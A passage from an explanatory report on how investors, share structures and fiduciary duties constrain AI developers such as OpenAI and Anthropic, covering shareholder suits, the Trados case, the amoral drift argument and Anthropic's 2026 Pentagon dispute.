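| Suing over a Delaware PBC's balance of profit and mission | Needs 2 percent of the shares | Needs 2 percent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less |
| Appraisal in a merger | Usually available unless waived | Often unavailable if the holder receives listed shares |

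A stock market listing gives investors much more information. SpaceX's filing lists dealings that xAI's smaller investors may never have seen, including $506 million that xAI spent on goods and services from Tesla in 2025. SpaceX also planned to have its audit committee review transactions with directors, executives and large shareholders, and to exclude any committee member with an interest in the deal.

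Public shareholders can also pressure the leadership by selling their shares, even when nobody can outvote the founders, although a sale by one small shareholder has no noticeable effect.

A listing does not reliably make it easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic's listing made it far easier for shareholders to meet the threshold for challenging how its directors balance profit and mission. SpaceX used Texas law to make several kinds of suit harder. Its bylaws require shareholders to bring disputes to the state's business court or, if that court will not take the case, to arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees.

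A shareholder who wants to sue on SpaceX's behalf, for example over an unfair contract with another Musk company, must hold 3 percent of its shares, alone or with others. That was about $53 billion of stock at the listing price, so most former xAI investors cannot bring such a suit in practice. Valor's funds owned about 3.8 percent and could meet the threshold, but their founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor leases chips to the company.

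Proposals at SpaceX's annual meeting face a similar barrier. To make one, a shareholder must hold at least $1 million or 3 percent of the voting stock for six months and solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent of the votes, so anyone making a proposal has to ask Musk for support.

### What OpenAI's confidential filing leaves open

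OpenAI's investors have not yet had to accept this exchange. When the company disclosed its confidential filing on 8 June 2026, it had not decided on a listing date, according to AllMind. US rules let a company keep its draft prospectus private until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI's investors may know the proposed terms much earlier, but the public may have only a few weeks to examine them.

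The most important unknown is what would happen to the Foundation's right to choose OpenAI's whole board if the company went public. If that right continued unchanged, public shareholders would have less say over directors than Anthropic's shareholders, who vote on three seats. The Foundation's power would probably also qualify OpenAI for the exemptions that exchanges give to controlled companies.

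It is also unknown whether Altman or other executives would receive extra votes, or whether Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would hold voting stock. SoftBank's preferred stock is due to convert automatically to common stock in a listing, but the terms for most other investors are private. They may be able to veto a listing below a certain price, or may already have agreed to convert. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is a commercial contract and would not ordinarily end when its shares convert.

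A confidential filing does not commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI can still change the share classes, wait for a higher price or withdraw, and if it withdraws the draft before publication, the draft can remain secret.

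## Whose interests investors serve

Whether OpenAI lists its shares or stays private, most of its investors can use their votes and vetoes for their own benefit. An ordinary shareholder in a Delaware company generally owes nothing to the other shareholders or to the public. Directors and controlling shareholders have greater legal duties.

### Duties of directors and controllers

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and all its stockholders ahead of themselves. A venture capitalist on a board often also owes duties to the people whose money the fund invests. If the fund needs a quick sale and the company doesn't, the director can't vote in a way that satisfies both sets of duties.

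A controlling shareholder may not use its power to enrich itself at the other shareholders' expense. Since 2025, Delaware's statute has counted a shareholder as a controller if it has most of the votes, can choose most of the directors, or has at least a third of the votes plus managerial power that amounts to majority control. By that test, the OpenAI Foundation is a controller, and Anthropic's LTBT and its founders' company apparently are too. Microsoft, whose stake in OpenAI is below a third, probably is not.

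Greco and Guarnera explain that if disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders approve a controller's deal with its own company, the controller generally doesn't have to prove in court that the deal was fair. A controller buying out all the other stockholders needs both approvals for this protection.

Veto rights have occasionally been enough to make an investor a controller. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), the Court of Chancery found that a venture fund had used its vetoes to cut a software company off from other financing until it had to accept the fund's harsh terms. The fund had to pay damages. Under the 2025 definition of a controller, a fund with less than a third of the votes might avoid that liability.

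### Preferred against common shareholders: Trados

Preferred and common shareholders can want opposite things from the same company. The standard example is Trados, a maker of translation software that raised venture capital starting in 2000. Its preferred investors could veto new shares, changes to the number of directors and any sale of control, and together they could name five directors.

Trados was growing too slowly for its investors. The court opinion *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) quotes reports that a Trados director from Sequoia Capital sent to his partners in 2003. Revenue rose 25 percent that year, to $24.8 million, but the director expected Sequoia to recover its capital "at best", because it owned too little of the company to earn a meaningful return.

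In April 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive, who had repeatedly missed his budgets. It told the acting president to consult two of the investors' directors before taking any material action. It then adopted a plan that would pay managers for selling the company even if common shareholders got nothing. In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million:

| Recipient | Without the managers' plan | With it |
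| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, under the plan | $0 | $7.8 million |
| Preferred shareholders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Common shareholders | $2.1 million | $0 |

The preferred shareholders gave up $5.7 million to get managers on their side, and the common shareholders lost everything they would have received.

A simplified version shows why the two groups disagreed. Suppose preferred holders are owed the first $58 million from any sale, and the company can either sell for $60 million now or carry on, with an even chance of being worth $100 million or $20 million later. Both choices are worth $60 million on average, but selling gives preferred holders $58 million and common holders $2 million, while carrying on gives preferred holders an average of $39 million and common holders an average of $21 million.

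Laster held that directors must try to maximise the company's value for its residual claimants, the holders who are paid last. At Trados, these were the common shareholders. Most of the directors had a personal interest in the sale or were not independent of the investors, so the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. They won despite an unfair process, because Laster found that the common stock had no economic value before the sale either. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*, Berger (2013), who represented the directors, calls the facts common at venture-backed companies.

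This conflict was dormant at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because most of their investors' shares were worth far more than the sums the investors could reclaim in a sale. It would return if a developer's value fell sharply. Investors with priority would then prefer a safe exit, while founders and staff with common stock would have more reason to gamble on a new model. Investors might be the more cautious group, but only about financial risk.

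### The duty at a public benefit corporation

Few people can enforce the duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit against the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a court must accept a director's balance if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that someone of sound judgment might approve. Owning a lot of the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. A charter can also exempt directors who have no conflict from most damages for a bad balance.

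The leading case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerns MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans. When MPower was running short of cash in 2025, a committee of independent directors accepted financing from two lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

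The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in July 2026. Greco and Guarnera note that the shareholders conceded the committee's independence and challenged only its treatment of their financial interests, not how it weighed the other two interests. The court left open whether it might review a PBC's change of control more strictly in another case.

A shareholder could also sue directors for giving too little weight to safety. At a listed PBC, the shareholder would need to own $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price. Some early employees probably own that much. But the statute would require them to show that no sensible person would have released a particular model, and a court would rarely find that.

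Shareholders have more reason to sue over lost profits than over lax safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes this point about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Certain large shareholders can sue the trustees, and might do so if the trustees harm the company, but presumably not if they allow something unsafe and profitable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that some investors may instead pay less for a public benefit corporation's stock, which would penalise the company for its mission without a lawsuit.

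### What different investors want

All investors want their shares to rise in value, but most also want something else:

| Investor | Other aims | Likely view of caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venture fund | A sale or listing in time to repay its own investors, typically within about ten years | Accepts large risks for very large gains |
| Cloud or chip company | Sales of compute, access to models, or an edge over a rival | Wants heavier use of its products |
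| Sovereign fund | Local industry, diplomatic ties, long-term wealth | Depends on the state |
| Philanthropic early backer | Safer AI | Favours it, but usually has a small stake |
| Diversified fund | Growth across the whole market | Should favour it when the whole economy is at risk |

A venture fund relies on one or two enormous successes to pay for its failures. Suppose it puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. A company that safely doubles the fund's money returns $20 million. If that company instead takes a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of returning 50 times the investment, and otherwise nothing, the fund's average return is $50 million. The fund can accept a 90 percent chance of failure because it has 19 other companies, while most founders have only one.

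Cloud and chip companies answer to their own shareholders, who have rewarded them for close ties to AI developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Samsung lost more than $120 billion of market value amid worries that it was falling behind in AI, and that Microsoft's shares fell on news of Sam Altman's dismissal. A cloud or chip company may therefore want a developer it has invested in to keep releasing models even when the return on its stake alone would not justify the risk.

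The governments behind sovereign funds may want data centres or influence. Dario Amodei warned Anthropic's staff in a July 2025 message, which leaked to *Wired*, that Gulf investors could gain some soft power from the prospect of investing in later rounds. He proposed to take their money and refuse other demands. Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led an Anthropic round seven months later. It is not publicly known whether MGX asked for anything besides shares.

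Among investors, philanthropic backers have the goals closest to the developer's stated mission. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such investors are too few to supply tens of billions of dollars, so their share shrinks as the company grows.

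Diversified funds, such as pension and index funds, have the strongest financial reason to worry about harm that a developer causes to others. Suppose delaying a model would reduce the value of a $1 trillion developer by $20 billion, while releasing it now carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that destroys the developer and costs other companies $4 trillion.

| Investor | Loss if the developer delays | Average loss from releasing now |
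| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns 1% of the developer only | $200 million | $100 million |
| Owns 1% of every company | $200 million | $500 million |

The first investor prefers release and the second prefers delay. Neither calculation includes deaths, or losses to people who own no shares.

But the diversified fund would struggle to act on its preference. A fund with 1 percent of the votes has little influence, and other investors would share the benefit of any effort it made. The law doesn't help much either. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued in a lawsuit that its directors should consider the damage Meta did to diversified shareholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that company. Directors of a PBC have more freedom to consider such damage, but need not give it any particular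 weight.

### The case for investors as a check

The best argument for giving investors power is that founders and mission guardians make mistakes too. Fried and Reiter describe such guardians as agents who answer only to themselves. A company cannot easily tie their pay to how well they do their job, because nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" closely enough. Investors have a clearer goal, and they lose money if a leader commits fraud or makes a reckless acquisition.

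Investors also have some practical advantages. The larger ones see the accounts, and venture capitalists often know the industry well. Investors have different interests, so a chief executive cannot win them all over with one favour. They can also refuse to put in more money. But these advantages apply mostly to financial mistakes, because the reports investors normally receive cover a company's finances, not its models' dangerous capabilities.

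A trust or foundation adds another check, but Jesse Fried told Gioino that needing its agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither adopted such a structure. Either they thought the drawbacks were too great, or they expected investors to think so.

### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed the idea of "amoral drift" in 2017 to explain why a listed company might abandon social commitments that most of its shareholders support. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 while it maintains a costly safety practice. A bidder who plans to drop the practice offers $110. The process then runs as follows:

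1. A shareholder with one of ten million shares knows that refusing the offer will almost certainly not change the result.
2. The shareholder therefore feels responsible for only a tiny part of the harm and takes the extra $10.
3. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds even if most of them would have voted to keep the practice.
4. Directors who foresee this drop the practice themselves, before a bidder appears.

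Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price, so a company can drift towards doing so even without a takeover bid.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, applied this argument to AI companies in December 2023, soon after the crisis at OpenAI. He argued that developers need so much cash that even creative governance would struggle to restrain the profit motive. Fried and Reiter cite Gad Weiss's related point that venture investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to make a company put less weight on safety.

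*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to private developers, which have no scattered shareholders or hostile bidders. It attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who own equity and could also cripple the company by leaving, whereas ordinary shareholders can only sell or complain. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened shareholders while paying staff and suppliers in equity, so they may have defended themselves against the wrong group.

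One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, however, and research on similar targets at other companies found that executives almost always meet them. Harm from a model might also appear long after an employee's shares vest, which typically takes about three years.

Another remedy is a loan that converts into stock if the company abandons its mission. The conversion would dilute existing owners, giving them a reason to protect the mission. But few lenders are willing to accept the low return this requires.

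The November 2023 crisis fits the superstakeholder theory well, because staff and Microsoft together defeated a board that owed investors nothing. But the chapter describes its account of the crisis as speculation, and one case can't show that drift is inevitable. Leaders also often want growth as much as investors do, and OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to end the profit cap.

Drift is also hard to define. The lawyers who designed the LTBT wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic's founders thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. On that view, higher revenue serves the mission. Others disagree. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

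### Investors and Anthropic's Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 tested how investors behave when a safety commitment threatens revenue. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because the law already prohibited those uses.

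On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy considers Hegseth's statement an attempt to destroy the company. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The military contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because Hegseth said every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic disputed his authority to demand this. Business customers brought in about 80 percent of its revenue, and many might have had to choose between Anthropic and the government.

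Investors responded within days. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors used their contacts in the Trump administration to calm the dispute with the Pentagon. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the possible designation but did not name Anthropic.

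The investors who spoke to Anthropic said they supported the company and wanted a settlement. Reuters does not report that they demanded an end to the two exceptions. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person described "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could not give in without alienating staff and customers who admired his position.

Amazon was more careful in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon had other business with the government to protect. Other backers' silence is harder to interpret, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

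Mathews spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that adversaries were pursuing the same military capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing, even if it cost the company money. Some of the six had only indirect stakes, and one had recently sold, so their views are weak evidence of what the largest holders wanted.

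Amodei did not give up the exceptions in the first week, and Axios reported in June that the dispute remained unresolved. The investors had few ways to force him to. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and the usual investor vetoes do not cover a dispute over the terms of a sale. They could have threatened to stay out of the next round, but demand for the shares was so high that the threat would have been weak. Their lobbying supports part of the drift argument, since a safety commitment drew pressure as soon as it endangered sales. It also counts against the stronger version, in which such pressure always succeeds.

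### Backers who asked for more safety

Two early backers of frontier developers are known to have sought more caution. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then entirely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The grant-maker hoped this would give it a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

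Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, and in that time OpenAI created its capped-profit partnership and took Microsoft's first $1 billion. He may have agreed with both decisions, and what he said in board meetings is not public. The grant came with a board seat but no special power to block decisions.

Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's Series A round, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Anthropic raised another $450 million two months later. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's early donors, also signed the letter, about two weeks after incorporating xAI.

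Open Philanthropy was a donor, and Tallinn addressed the whole industry, so neither case shows what would happen if a large shareholder made its next investment depend on safety tests. Investors may have set such conditions privately. Confidentiality terms would normally keep both these conditions and any requests to move faster out of public view.

### Restraining a leader and protecting the public

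An investor can restrain a company's leader without making anyone outside it safer. Trados's investors had enough power to replace the chief executive and arrange a sale, and they used it to get their money out. At an AI developer, the same powers could help or harm the public:

| Investor's action | Effect on the leader | Effect on the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks a merger that favours the founder | Stops a self-interested deal | Probably small |
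| Refuses to fund a large training run | Forces a delay or a search for other money | Could slow a dangerous model, or let a less careful rival lead |
| Helps dismiss a chief executive who delays a model for testing | Ends the leader's control | Could be very harmful |
| Demands better protection of model weights | Adds cost and oversight | Probably good, since theft would hurt the investor too |

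Investors' interests match the public's when an accident would cost the company more than it saved by taking the risk. For example, if model weights are stolen, the developer loses its most valuable asset and criminals may gain a dangerous tool. Their interests diverge for the worst accidents, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm costs them nothing as its owners.

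*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when a developer's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Investors sometimes can, but they have no duty to refuse on the public's behalf. According to *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023), Tallarita concluded that governments would have to take over that role, and compared the controls needed for catastrophic AI risks with those for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens.

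Elected governments have a better claim than investors to represent the public, but they can push a developer to loosen its limits. In the Pentagon dispute, the US government tried to remove two restrictions that Anthropic wanted to keep, and the company's investors had a financial reason to help the two sides reach a deal.
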